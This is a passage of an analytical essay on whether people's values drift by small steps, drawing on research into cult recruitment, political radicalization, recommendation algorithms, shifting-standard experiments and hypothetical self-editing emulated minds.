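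Each stage of recruitment gives people a chance to leave, so those who stay may have been willing from the start, as may also be true of Milgram's teachers who continued past 150 volts. Or the stages may have made them willing.

Drop-out rates can't separate these explanations. The nine of Galanter's 104 recruits who joined may have arrived ready to join, and the workshops merely found them. But if all 104 had arrived alike, and each had a 30% chance of going on at each of two decisions, about nine would still have joined, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 9%. In fact, 30 of the 104 went on at the first point and nine of those 30 at the second, which is about 30% each time.

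Average attitudes can mislead in the same way. If ten visitors' enthusiasm for the group runs from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. If the seven least enthusiastic go home, the average rises to 9, although nobody has become keener. Galanter found that the people who continued after two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who left. They may have arrived that way or become so over the weekend.

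Some evidence suggests that cults attract people who are already inclined to join. Rudin, a critic of cults, reports Galanter's finding that 90% of members had already been interested or involved in another cult. Barker compared members with people who nearly joined and with outsiders, and found few large differences in education, mental health or family background. The answer that best distinguished the groups concerned their ideals when they met the church. Members were especially likely to say they had wanted "something" without knowing what. This sounds like a disposition to join, but people gave the answer afterwards, and a convert might well remember having searched for whatever he later found.

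Unlike recruits, the children of church members did not volunteer for a workshop, so the church had not sorted them, and they spent far longer among believers than any recruit. Barker found that a large majority of the first such cohort had left. If exposure alone produced lasting commitment, more of them should have stayed. However, a person can leave a movement and keep much of what it taught, and growing up with beliefs isn't the same as approaching them by steps.

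The evidence for change is mostly anecdotal. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes attending a three-day workshop at Camp K, the church's other Californian camp, under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing and did not find it, but she felt the members influencing her in subtle and powerful ways. Because she went to study the church, sorting can't explain her reaction as easily as it could explain a volunteer's. Still, she was one person, and she described an influence rather than a lasting change in what she cared about.

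Leal's reversal may also reflect a change in values. At the bus station, she rejected the idea of joining any religious group, and three weeks later, when she knew this one's members, she accepted it. But if she stayed because she liked them, she may have learned something about the group without changing what she wanted from life.

### Ties outside the group

Friends and family outside the church may have affected who joined as much as the workshops did. Galanter found that people who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later in the sequence, but joiners and late dropouts did not differ in their acceptance of its beliefs or their closeness to the group. So in the last stages, whether people stayed apparently depended on their outside ties and no longer on their beliefs.

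That comparison rests on about nine joiners and 21 later dropouts. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds one standard deviation, so the joiners could have been noticeably more convinced without the tests detecting it. But the finding about outside ties fits earlier work. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who studied some of the church's first American converts without naming the group, argued in 1965 that people converted when they formed close bonds with members and had few attachments to outsiders who might object. They also thought converts were already looking for a religious answer to their problems, so their account includes both sorting and changing. Barker reports that two sociologists, Long and Hadden, later called this a "social drift" model and asked whether it was really so different from brainwashing.

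Weak ties could work through either process. A person with few friends gives up less by joining, so the workshops would tend to select lonely people. Outside ties could also slow a change that would otherwise continue, because an old friend remembers what the recruit used to think and can see how he has changed, while church members have known him only since he arrived. The friend who holds Gandhi's possessions is a similar check on further change.

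The programme itself weakened such ties. Molko's parents flew to California to see him and stayed for a week, but spent only a few hours with him, always with church members present. Leal refused to leave the house with her parents because she feared they would have her abducted, which they eventually did. Counting a recruit's friends after several weeks of this would not show how many he had at the start.

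Small steps can also continue after a person joins. In November 1978 more than 900 members of the People's Temple, a group led by the American minister Jim Jones, died at their settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. Barker notes that the community had rehearsed the suicide several times. A rehearsal makes the final act resemble something people have already done, much as each of Milgram's switches resembled the one before. But the deaths are poor evidence of what members had come to want, because nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and gunmen shot several people who tried to escape.

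### How could researchers tell?

To separate sorting from changing, researchers would need to question people, including everyone who leaves, before their first contact with a group, after every stage, and some months later. They could randomly assign applicants to start now or wait three months. If the workshops only sort people, the early answers should predict who joins, and those who attend should change no more than those who wait. If they change people, those who attend should move towards the group's values, including some who later decide not to join.

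Barker's data came closer to this than most. Field reports in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* that they covered 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. Comparing such groups can show what kind of person joins, but showing that anyone changed requires questioning the same people more than once.

Even that would not show that the size of the steps mattered. To test that, researchers would have to invite some applicants to the whole course and tell them its full length and purpose upfront, and invite others to the same course one stage at a time. Nobody appears to have tried this with a religious group. No ethics committee would allow the deception that Molko and Leal described, but any organisation with a demanding introductory course could run an honest version by varying how much of the course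 newcomers agree to at first.

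## Do people become political extremists by small steps?

Terrorist groups have a practical reason to take in recruits gradually, since any newcomer might be a police informer. McCauley and Moskalenko, in *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization*, describe the usual sequence, based on interviews with former members. At first a recruit carries unimportant messages or acts as a lookout. Later he delivers a weapon, and later still he drives a senior member to a meeting. He uses a gun or a bomb himself only after many such tests, though suicide bombers are an exception.

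Radicalization is a shift in a person's opinions or actions towards supporting or using political violence. The graded tasks are good evidence that groups use small steps, but weaker evidence that those steps turn people into extremists, because the tasks may only separate the willing from the unwilling, as the Unification Church's workshops may have done.

### A staircase and twelve mechanisms

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared the path to terrorism to a staircase that narrows as it rises. As *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) summarises the model, people on the ground floor feel unjustly treated. Those who climb look for a remedy, grow angry at those they blame, come to see terrorism as morally justified, join a terrorist group, and finally dehumanise enemy civilians enough to attack them. In this model, nobody can skip a floor or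 take the floors out of order.

Some terrorists reached Moghaddam's fourth floor before his third. Marc Sageman, who studied 172 participants in jihad against the West, gave examples of people who joined a militant group through friends or relatives and adopted its ideology only afterwards.

In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2008) proposed twelve mechanisms instead of a staircase. A person can radicalize through any of them, and usually does so through several at once.

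| Level | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal grievance | People want revenge for harm to themselves or their families |
| Individual | Political grievance | Events that affect a group or cause anger people who identify with it |
| Individual | Slippery slope | Each act helps to justify a slightly more extreme one |
| Individual | Love | People follow a friend, partner or relative into the group |
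| Group | Polarization | Discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme |
| Group | Isolation and threat | Members cut off from outsiders rely on each other to judge right and wrong |
| Group | Competition for supporters | Rival groups outdo each other in violence for the same cause |
| Group | Conflict with the state | Repression drives out the less committed and hardens those who stay |
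| Group | Internal rivalry | Pressure to agree splits the group into hostile factions |
| Mass public | Reaction to attack | An enemy's violence unites people against it |
| Mass public | Hate | Long conflict makes the enemy seem less than human |
| Mass public | Martyrdom | Deaths for the cause inspire others to fight |

The list of mechanisms has changed over the years. One version added the search for status and thrills. The latest, *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026), includes "unfreezing", the loss of social ties that opens a person to new ideas and new comrades. A bereavement, a war or a move to a foreign city can cause this loss. People who joined the Unification Church also had weak outside ties. But a list that can grow to fit new cases is hard to test, and McCauley and Moskalenko accept that none of the mechanisms predicts with certainty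 who will radicalize.

Polarization has the best experimental support. Researchers bring together strangers who lean the same way on some issue, let them discuss it, and find that their average opinion has moved further in that direction. Participants give their opinions on questionnaires that only the researcher sees, so they are not just going along with the group in public. McCauley and Moskalenko give two compatible explanations. One is that most of the new arguments people hear favour the side they were already on. The other is that people admire members who are more extreme than average and don't want to be less extreme than average themselves.

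That second process resembles comparison with the last step, because the average moves whenever the group does. A member who keeps pace with the average could end up far from his original opinion without ever standing out. This is an extrapolation, though, since one discussion among strangers doesn't show how far a group would move after a hundred.

### Adrian Mikhailov, coachman

McCauley and Moskalenko's *Friction* (2011) illustrates each mechanism with historical cases. The blog Vridar's index to these cases, *How Radicalization Happens to Them and Us* (2016), lists Osama bin Laden under both political grievance and the slippery slope, which shows that one life can easily illustrate more than one mechanism. The main example of the slippery slope is Adrian Mikhailov, a Russian revolutionary of the 1870s, whose story Vridar retells from the book.

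Mikhailov was an orphan who wanted to help Russia's peasants. As a student in Moscow he joined a small commune that started a farm, hoping to live among the peasants and persuade them that political change could improve their lives. The peasants would not listen to any criticism of the tsar. Mikhailov then trained as a blacksmith so he could go back to them. Before he went, activists in St Petersburg invited him to explain Marx's economics, and he joined Land and Freedom, the forerunner of the terrorist group People's Will. He found its members charming and called them a family, but he still left for the countryside and worked there until his health failed.

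By then the leading activists had given up on persuading peasants and wanted to get rid of the tsar. They gave Mikhailov three jobs:

1. He drove the coach in an attempt to free a prominent activist from prison. The rescue failed, but he had now taken part in a crime. He asked to return to the peasants, and his comrades refused because they had too much work and too few people.
2. He drove again in a more daring attempt to free several prisoners. It failed too. He asked again to leave, and they refused again.
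3. He drove for the men who assassinated General Mezentsev, the head of the tsar's political police. This time the plan worked.

*Spies and Trials*, a history of Russian émigrés and the police who watched them, dates the killing to 1878 and names the assassin as Stepniak, another revolutionary. Mikhailov hid in the countryside. Months later his comrades called him back to help set up a newspaper, and the police caught him.

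Each job presumably made the next one easier to assign. After the first, the group had a driver who would break the law and keep quiet about it. After the second, he had experience, and he had twice given way when they refused to let him go. The third job required the same driving, but its purpose had changed from freeing friends to killing a man. Each step was therefore small if he thought only about his own part, but the last was very large if he thought about its purpose.

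McCauley and Moskalenko explain the slope by dissonance and compare it with Milgram's rising shocks. Mikhailov fits this explanation poorly. He asked twice to leave, which we would not expect of someone who was talking himself into violence, and the requests suggest that he still wanted what he had wanted at the start. The tone of his later account of his life proves little. He wrote warmly about the peasants and briefly, without emotion, about the conspiracies, but an accomplice to murder has other reasons to be brief about it. Loyalty to his friends seems to have kept him from leaving, which is the mechanism McCauley and Moskalenko call love.

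Omar Hammami, an American from Alabama, changed his opinions first. He converted to Islam and adopted a strict form of it that rejected politics and condemned the killing of innocents. The battle of Fallujah in Iraq renewed his interest in politics, and later, while living in Egypt, he began calling online for resistance to Ethiopia's 2006 invasion of Somalia. He then went to Somalia, after telling his family that he was looking for work in Dubai. He told his wife that he was away so long because he had lost his passport. He joined the militant group al-Shabaab and appeared in a video with his face covered. He could still have turned back after each of these steps, until he showed his face in a later video.

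Nobody had to hold Hammami there, as Mikhailov's comrades had held Mikhailov. But Hammami's first big change came from news of a battle, not from anything he had already done. He later explained that he could not stay neutral while Americans attacked his "brothers". He may have cared just as much about fellow Muslims when he avoided politics, and changed his mind only about what that concern required him to do. If so, his change of opinion was not clearly a change of values.

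### Opinion and action

McCauley and Moskalenko originally pictured radicalization as one pyramid, with a wide base of sympathisers and a few terrorists at the top. They now use separate pyramids for opinion and action, as defined in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026). The opinion pyramid rises from neutrality to the belief that one has a personal moral duty to commit violence. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing, through legal activism and illegal action, to terrorism.

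They separated the two pyramids because we can't infer a person's position on one from their position on the other. Most people with radical opinions never act on them. In Northern Ireland, many people marched for the republican cause, but very few became directly involved with the Provisional IRA. Some people also take radical action without holding radical opinions. Sophia Perovskaya, a leader of People's Will, at first objected to using violence, but took part in its assassination attempts out of loyalty to her lover, Andrei Zhelyabov.

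Legal activism may not be a lower step on the way to violence, either. Surveys of what people say they would do for a cause support treating activism and illegal radical action as separate dimensions. Bartlett, Birdwell and King (2010), whose study McCauley and Moskalenko review, compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslims who held radical opinions, all from the same five Western countries. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, the reverse of what one would expect if protest usually led to terrorism. But the researchers interviewed 20 of the radicals in depth, while their information on the terrorists came from court records and news reports, which are less likely to mention an old protest march.

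If opinion and action form two separate pyramids, there is no single path to extremism. Someone can come to hold radical opinions and never act on them, or commit a serious crime for a cause he only half believes in. The step from radical opinion to violence most needs explaining, though it is only one floor among several in Moghaddam's staircase model.

### How long does it take?

Estimates of the speed of radicalization used to rest on impressions. An FBI official told researchers that the police had "a matter of days, not weeks" to intervene, while most social scientists thought the process took years. Klausen, Campion and colleagues tried to measure the speed in 68 Americans who had grown up in the United States and committed terrorist offences inspired by al-Qaeda (*Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, 2015).

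The researchers worked backwards from each person's arrest or attack. Using court documents, online posts and press interviews, they looked for the date when he first showed each of 24 behaviours, such as seeking out a new religious authority or training with firearms. They had assigned each behaviour beforehand to one of four stages adapted from a New York Police Department model. A computer program then checked whether the behaviours appeared in the expected order.

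| Period | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| From first exploring extremist ideas to arrest or attack | just over 5 years | a little over 4 years |
| From detachment from an earlier life to arrest or attack | 2.85 years | about 2.5 years |

Much of the order matched the model. Personal crises and disillusionment came early in the timeline in over 90% of cases. Lifestyle changes and attempts to convert others came when expected in over 80%. Immersion in a group of fellow extremists came at the expected stage only about 60% of the time, and otherwise came earlier. Dropping out of school, which many experts regard as an early warning, was uncommon and usually followed radicalization when it did happen.

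These figures are useful for duration, but a process that lasts four years need not consist of small steps. Shelton Bell, a teenager in Florida, studied Islam for a year or two before he first spoke of waging jihad in May 2012. By July he was running night-time training sessions, and in September he left for the Middle East. Najibullah Zazi, a coffee vendor in Manhattan, flew to Pakistan in 2008 after about two years of listening to radical sermons with friends. He meant to train with the Taliban, but within months al-Qaeda's planners had persuaded him to go home and attack New York instead.

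The study also missed most of the recent offenders, because most of its cases came from before social media became the main place for radicalization. Prosocial World's *What is Radicalization?* (2023) claims that the internet has made the process much faster, but offers no measurements.

Some cases are faster. Wafa Idriss, the first Palestinian woman to carry out a suicide bombing, seems to have done so within two weeks of deciding to become a bomber. McCauley and Moskalenko believe such cases attract attention because they are rare, though they say they did not study this systematically.

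### The people who stopped

All 68 of Klausen's subjects committed an offence. The study excluded anyone who watched the same videos and quarrelled with the same imams but then lost interest. Other research on terrorists' lives usually leaves such people out too, so we cannot tell how often an early step leads to a later one.

Klausen and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the United States has 300 homegrown jihadist terrorists and a Muslim population of 3 million, or one terrorist per 10,000 people. If 90% of the terrorists had once looked for a new religious authority, and 3% of the rest of that population had too, that would be 270 terrorists and about 90,000 other people. Only about one in 330 of the people who took this step would have become a terrorist, even though almost every terrorist had taken it.

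Klausen and colleagues reply that the right comparison group is unclear, since neither "Muslims" nor "young men" is a sensible population to draw it from, and that terrorism is too rare for reliable statistics about risk. They aim to describe how people became terrorists. That is a fair defence of their timelines, but they also hope to show that a person who does A and B is likely to go on to C, and testing that requires data that include people who stopped at B.

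Derfoufi's *Radicalization's Core* studied politically active British Muslims in places where violent extremists were seeking recruits. They had lived through the supposed causes and triggers of radicalization, and some had met violent extremists, but they rejected terrorism. Derfoufi argues that their radical politics helped them resist it. In their account of conflict with the state, McCauley and Moskalenko also expect that when the police crack down on an illegal march, most of those who took part will give up and only a tiny fraction will go underground.

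Meta-analyses of risk factors have the advantage that many of the studies they combine include people who never radicalized. The largest, *Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization* (2021) by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, found that demographic traits such as age and education generally had small effects. Risk factors for ordinary crime, such as low self-control and deviant friends, tended to have larger effects. But most of the underlying studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether anyone changed gradually.

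### Do video recommendations lead people on?

Online video seems ideal for testing the step model, because a website can record every video a person watches and its recommendations might keep pushing viewers in one direction. The theory is that YouTube suggests a video slightly more extreme than the last, the viewer watches it, and the process repeats.

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed more than 72 million comments on political channels. Many people who commented on milder channels critical of "political correctness" later commented on white-nationalist ones. This is evidence of gradual movement among viewers, but it doesn't show that YouTube's recommendations caused that movement. People who comment are also probably keener than the average viewer.

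Records of what people watched gave less support to the theory. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019, and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. Viewers often arrived from other websites or through searches. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 people in 2020. Most of those who watched extremist channels already had high levels of racial and gender resentment, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere. People who did not subscribe seldom received recommendations for such videos and seldom followed the few they got.

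What people watch partly determines what they are recommended, so observing viewers can't fully separate their tastes from the influence of the recommendations. In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues reported an experiment with automated accounts that first copied real people's viewing histories. Some accounts then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed only the recommendations. Those that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than those that kept copying, especially when the person they had copied watched a lot of it.

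*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested experimentally whether a slanted series of videos changes opinions. Researchers built a site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes. A brief session can't rule out the slow effect over months that the step model predicts.

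YouTube also changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline material, so the later studies may have tested a safer version than the one that first caused alarm. A recommendation system could still harm a few people without shifting the average. The field's main gaps include studies that follow people over time or test causes, according to *Radicalization and the internet*, a 2026 review of 382 publications. The evidence so far suggests that most viewers of extreme videos went looking for them, which resembles sorting more than gradual change.

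### Individual psychology or conflict between groups?

Sociologists also object that the slope treats radicalization as something that happens inside one person. Malthaner (2017), in *Radicalization*, traces how the word's meaning changed. Scholars of the protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s used it to mean an escalating conflict between a movement and its opponents. After jihadist attacks by young men who had grown up in Europe, it came to mean an individual's gradual adoption of extremist ideas.

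Donatella della Porta's comparison of left-wing movements in Italy and Germany is the leading example of the older approach. She found that violence grew out of repeated clashes with the police, in which each side adapted to the other's tactics. This escalation also changed how activists saw their enemies and could replace their original objectives with new ones. That comes close to value drift, but an activist's own past acts explain only part of the change, because activists were also responding to the police.

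The idea is older than the modern research. *When do individuals radicalize* (Coolsaet, 2022) quotes an author named Zenker, who asked in 1897 how many people had become anarchists only because the authorities treated them as criminals on suspicion of anarchism. Conflict can also change people suddenly. Volker Speitel, who supported imprisoned members of Germany's Red Army Faction, said that one prisoner's death on hunger strike and his own decision to take up arms "were one and the same thing".

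McCauley and Moskalenko largely agree with the sociologists. In their 2008 article, they count ten of their twelve mechanisms as reactions to a perceived threat to one's group, and conclude that terrorism results more from conflict between groups than from individual psychology. But individual psychology is still needed to explain why thousands of protesters can face the same police and only a few take up arms.

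Sociologists also study individual paths, and some describe a gradual process. Low-risk activism can prepare people for riskier acts by letting them try out a new role, make friends in the movement and pick up its values. This version of the slope relies more on friendships than on self-justification, so it fits Mikhailov's story better.

If conflict drives most radicalization, radicalization should also reverse when the conflict eases. Palestinian support for suicide attacks fell in the hopeful period after the Oslo peace accords, and the attacks slowed dramatically. Both rose to new highs when the peace process collapsed and the second uprising began. The polls measured public opinion rather than the bombers' views, so they can't show whether any individual became less extreme. But if people had justified each step to themselves, as the dissonance account supposes, public opinion should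 have changed more slowly.

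## Do people notice when their standards change slowly?

When a group's opinions shift, a member whose views move with the average may not realise how much they have changed. The step model assumes that anyone whose standards change gradually similarly loses track of where they started. Psychologists have tested whether people's standards shift with what they have recently seen, and whether people can tell that their own views have changed.

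### Blue dots and unethical proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people widen a category when examples of it become rare. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in stages after the 200th dot and stayed at 6% from the 351st. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while those who saw a constant mixture hardly changed.

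| What people judged | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Blue dots became rare | People called more in-between dots blue |
| Dots | 39 | The same, with a warning beforehand | The same shift |
| Dots | 91 | The same, with some people asked or paid to stay consistent | A shift in every group |
| Dots | 37 | Blue dots became rare either gradually or abruptly | Much the same shift either way |
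| Dots | 22 | Blue dots became common | People called fewer in-between dots blue |
| Faces | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | People saw more neutral faces as threats |
| Research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals became rare | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

In the last experiment, students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which online raters had already scored. The proposals ranged from clearly ethical (asking volunteers to list cities they would like to visit) to clearly unethical (asking them to lick frozen faeces). One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch. Unethical proposals made up a third of those shown at first, but only about three of the last 72. By then, students were rejecting ambiguous proposals of a kind they had accepted earlier.

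This comes close to directly measuring comparison with the last step, because people apparently judged each item against those they had just seen. But the students' ethical standards became stricter. Gandhi's decline would require the opposite change, in which a person who sees more and more bad proposals begins to approve some he would once have rejected. Levari and colleagues tested that direction only with dots. The students may also have assumed that an ethics board should reject some proposals, and kept looking for ones to reject without becoming more concerned about the volunteers.

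Students ended up with much the same standard whether the mixture changed gradually or abruptly. But the researchers measured that standard over the last 200 dots, when the students who faced an abrupt drop had already seen about 400 dots in the new proportions. The experiment therefore does not show whether an abrupt change is easier to notice while it is happening.

Asking people to be consistent didn't prevent the shift. It was about 27% larger among people who were asked than among people who weren't, as measured by the main coefficient in the researchers' statistical model. It was about 30% smaller when the researchers also promised $10 to the five most consistent participants. Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018) that being aware of the problem is not enough to prevent it, and that no one yet knew what would.

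Feedback may partly determine how people's standards shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching for something rare usually miss more of the targets, which is the opposite of widening the category. Their experiments suggest that people widen the category when nobody tells them whether their answers are right, and that this shift can disappear or reverse when somebody does.

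Attempts to repeat this kind of result have been less successful. A 2022 experiment with 419 young women found that as pictures of thin bodies became common, they became more likely to judge average-sized bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that re-runs recent psychology experiments, repeated it with 201 women and found an effect about a seventh as large, which was not statistically significant. Clearer Thinking attributes this to the design, because women in the key group rarely saw bodies of the sizes people find hardest to classify. That explanation seems incomplete, because the original study had the same design and the replication's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original's.

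The dot experiments have had one informal test, which the researcher Lukas Röseler describes in a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*. He reports that he could reproduce the first experiment from the published materials, but that a student he supervised failed to replicate it with new participants online. He gives no sample size. The original team found the dot effect in five experiments, so it is probably real under their conditions, but the ethics result rests on one experiment with 84 students.

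### Remembering an old opinion

A person could notice that his standards had shifted if he remembered what they used to be. In *The perception of consistency in attitudes* (1973), Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. Some days later, students who agreed about busing discussed it in small groups. Each group included a well-prepared student who was working with the researchers and argued for the other side.

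The discussions changed many students' opinions on busing. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers as exactly as they could, and said they would check. The students remembered their old opinions as close to their new ones, while a comparison group that had not discussed busing remembered theirs fairly accurately.

Later research found the same error over longer periods and with other topics. Markus (1986) used a survey that had questioned the same Americans in 1973 and 1982. When asked in 1982 to recall their 1973 positions, they gave answers closer to their current views than to what they had said in 1973. Wolfe and Williams (2018) had students read an article that contradicted their belief about whether spanking children works. Those who changed their minds tended to remember their earlier belief as closer to their new one than it had been.

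People who can't remember an old opinion may guess it from their present one. This is sensible, since many opinions last for years, but it nearly always leads them to conclude that they haven't changed. Even a quick change can go unnoticed. Students in Goethals and Reckman's study misremembered their old views after a single conversation.

Memory can also exaggerate change. Conway and Ross (1984) found that students who had taken a study skills course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, though the course had not improved their grades. Students still on the waiting list did not make this error. Ross later argued that people reconstruct their past from their present and their beliefs about how much they are likely to have changed. On this account, people miss value drift mainly when they expect their values to be stable.

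### Altered answers

If memory is this unreliable, an accurate written record should help. *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) examines what happens when the record is wrong. Participants answered questions about current political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. They then asked participants to confirm the answers, and asked some of them to explain their reasons as well. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

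In the first experiment, the 140 participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained those answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. Participants who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

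People who accepted an altered answer may have had weak opinions that would have been easy to change anyway. Weak opinions can't so easily explain why giving reasons made a difference, because the researchers decided who had to give them. The result also fits the tuition-fee experiment, in which students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Here, participants argued for a view they mistakenly believed they already held. Self-perception could also have contributed, since the altered answers looked like their own.

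### Expecting to stay the same

A person who expected his values to change could take precautions, as Gandhi does with his fence. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued that people seldom expect such change. They questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 28-year-olds with the reports of 38-year-olds, since both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people reported more past change than younger people predicted for the same years.

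In another part of the study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay $80 to see a concert today by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

The main criticism is that people might predict their future change well but exaggerate how much they have already changed, which would also produce a gap between recalled and predicted change. The researchers checked this for personality against a separate survey that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that inaccurate predictions explained at least part of the gap. They had no equivalent check for values. Haas and Omura (2022) found that the gap was larger among Americans than among Japanese people, and that Americans viewed their past more negatively. So some of the gap may reflect how people like to see their former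 selves.

The method of prediction also matters. Someone who fills in a questionnaire as he expects to answer it in ten years may be sure that he will change but not know in which direction, so his best guess for each answer is the one he gives today. Likewise, the best forecast of the final position in the coin-toss model is the starting point. The concert question avoids this problem, because anyone who expects his taste to change in any direction should offer less for a future concert by his current favourite band. But a band that was popular ten years ago may be past its best, so people might offer less to see it now even if their taste hadn't changed.

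These people reported substantial past change, while Goethals and Reckman's students overlooked theirs. Ross's theory is consistent with both findings, because most people assume they matured over a decade, but few would expect their opinion on busing to have changed within a week.

### Watching someone else

Observers can miss gradual misconduct too, according to *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), although auditors, colleagues or friends might still notice a change that the person himself misses. Participants saw photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, along with an estimate of the amount. They decided whether to sign a statement that the estimate was within 10% of the truth. One group saw estimates near $10 for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same $14.

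In the first of four experiments, participants earned more by approving higher estimates but risked a $5 fine if a random check caught them. They reportedly approved 52% of the $14 estimates after a gradual rise and 24% after a sudden one. In the last experiment, which paid them for accurate judgments, the figures were 19% and 3%.

Nobody now appears able to verify these numbers. The Atlantic reports that a Harvard Business School investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies any wrongdoing, and the 2009 paper is not one of the four. Her co-authors responded with Many Co-Authors, a public audit of their joint work. In its entry on the 2009 paper, Bazerman states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and that he never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added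 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment from the paper, which did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

The entry doesn't show that anyone falsified these data, but it means the paper can't be used as evidence that people overlook misconduct more easily when it is gradual. Even if the results are taken at face value, participants may have misjudged the pennies rather than tolerated dishonesty. In the second experiment, participants who had seen the gradual rise later estimated that the jars held $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group.

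Observers may also notice a small change and decide it isn't worth their trouble. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, taken from a 2003 law review article, argues that voters with limited time reasonably ignore minor changes in the law or defer to people they trust. It also argues that small steps could meet more resistance than one large one, because people who object to any tax rise might fight ten increases of two percentage points harder than a single increase of twenty. Neither argument is backed by an experiment.

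### What would a record of the start fix?

Misremembering is the easiest of these failures to correct. Goethals and Reckman had the students' original questionnaires and could have shown them their earlier answers. But the record has to be secure, because people often accept a false record of their views and then shift their views towards it.

Records of past verdicts can reveal a shifting standard better than a written principle can. Suppose a member of an ethics board writes down on his first day that he will reject unethical proposals. A year later he can reread this and believe he has kept to it, because the words are the same even though he now applies them differently. He would do better to keep some early proposals with his verdicts and judge them again from time to time without looking at the old answers. If he now rejects the itching plant proposal that he once approved, his standard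 has moved. The findings on feedback suggest that such a check could work, but they come from simple visual judgements, where an experimenter can decide in advance which answers are right.

A record of someone's past values would help less with predicting future change. Quoidbach's participants believed they had already changed a good deal, yet similar people expected little further change. Several dated records could show someone how fast his values had been changing, but he might accept that evidence and still think he had finished changing.

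A record also doesn't help if people don't consult it, like the busy voter who doesn't look up the old law, or if they no longer care about what it contains, like Gandhi at 95. Even if an emulation stored a copy of itself, the copy wouldn't give it the will to refuse the next step. A student who rereads her old questionnaire and finds that she used to oppose busing may conclude that she was wrong then.

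## What is different about an emulated mind that makes its own changes?

An emulation, unlike a person, could be copied and saved. Someone could later run the saved copy and ask it what it thought of the latest version, which would make the copy a better record of the emulation's earlier values than any questionnaire. Nobody has built an emulation that edits itself, so claims about how its values would change are inferred from how software works and from mathematical models of simpler agents.

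### Pressure, speed and side effects

In most of the human cases, other people, such as Milgram's experimenter, the staff at Boonville or Mikhailov's comrades, kept pushing in one direction. An emulation that edits itself could keep going without outside pressure. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes someone who has a bad day and edits his brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss, which used to repel him, now seems less unpleasant, so he edits a little more. This is similar to the murder pill case, except that nobody has to pay him, because each edit makes the next one more attractive.

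Competition could also push an emulated mind to change itself. Sotala compares future minds to viral RNA in a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman kept moving the RNA to fresh dishes that held all the materials it needed to copy itself. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because the strands that lost unnecessary parts copied themselves fastest. Sotala fears that minds which give up friendship, play or individuality might outcompete those that keep them. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since only fast copying brought success in Spiegelman's dishes, while an economy rewards many things and laws can forbid some of them.

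Employers could change which values are common without changing anyone's values. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If nobody stops her, she keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept, and copies of her may then make up a large share of all contract lawyers. This would change the typical lawyer's values by sorting, as in the cult workshops, and it could happen much faster because a copy needs no childhood or training. An employer could also combine sorting with real change by offering work only to copies that accept some edit.

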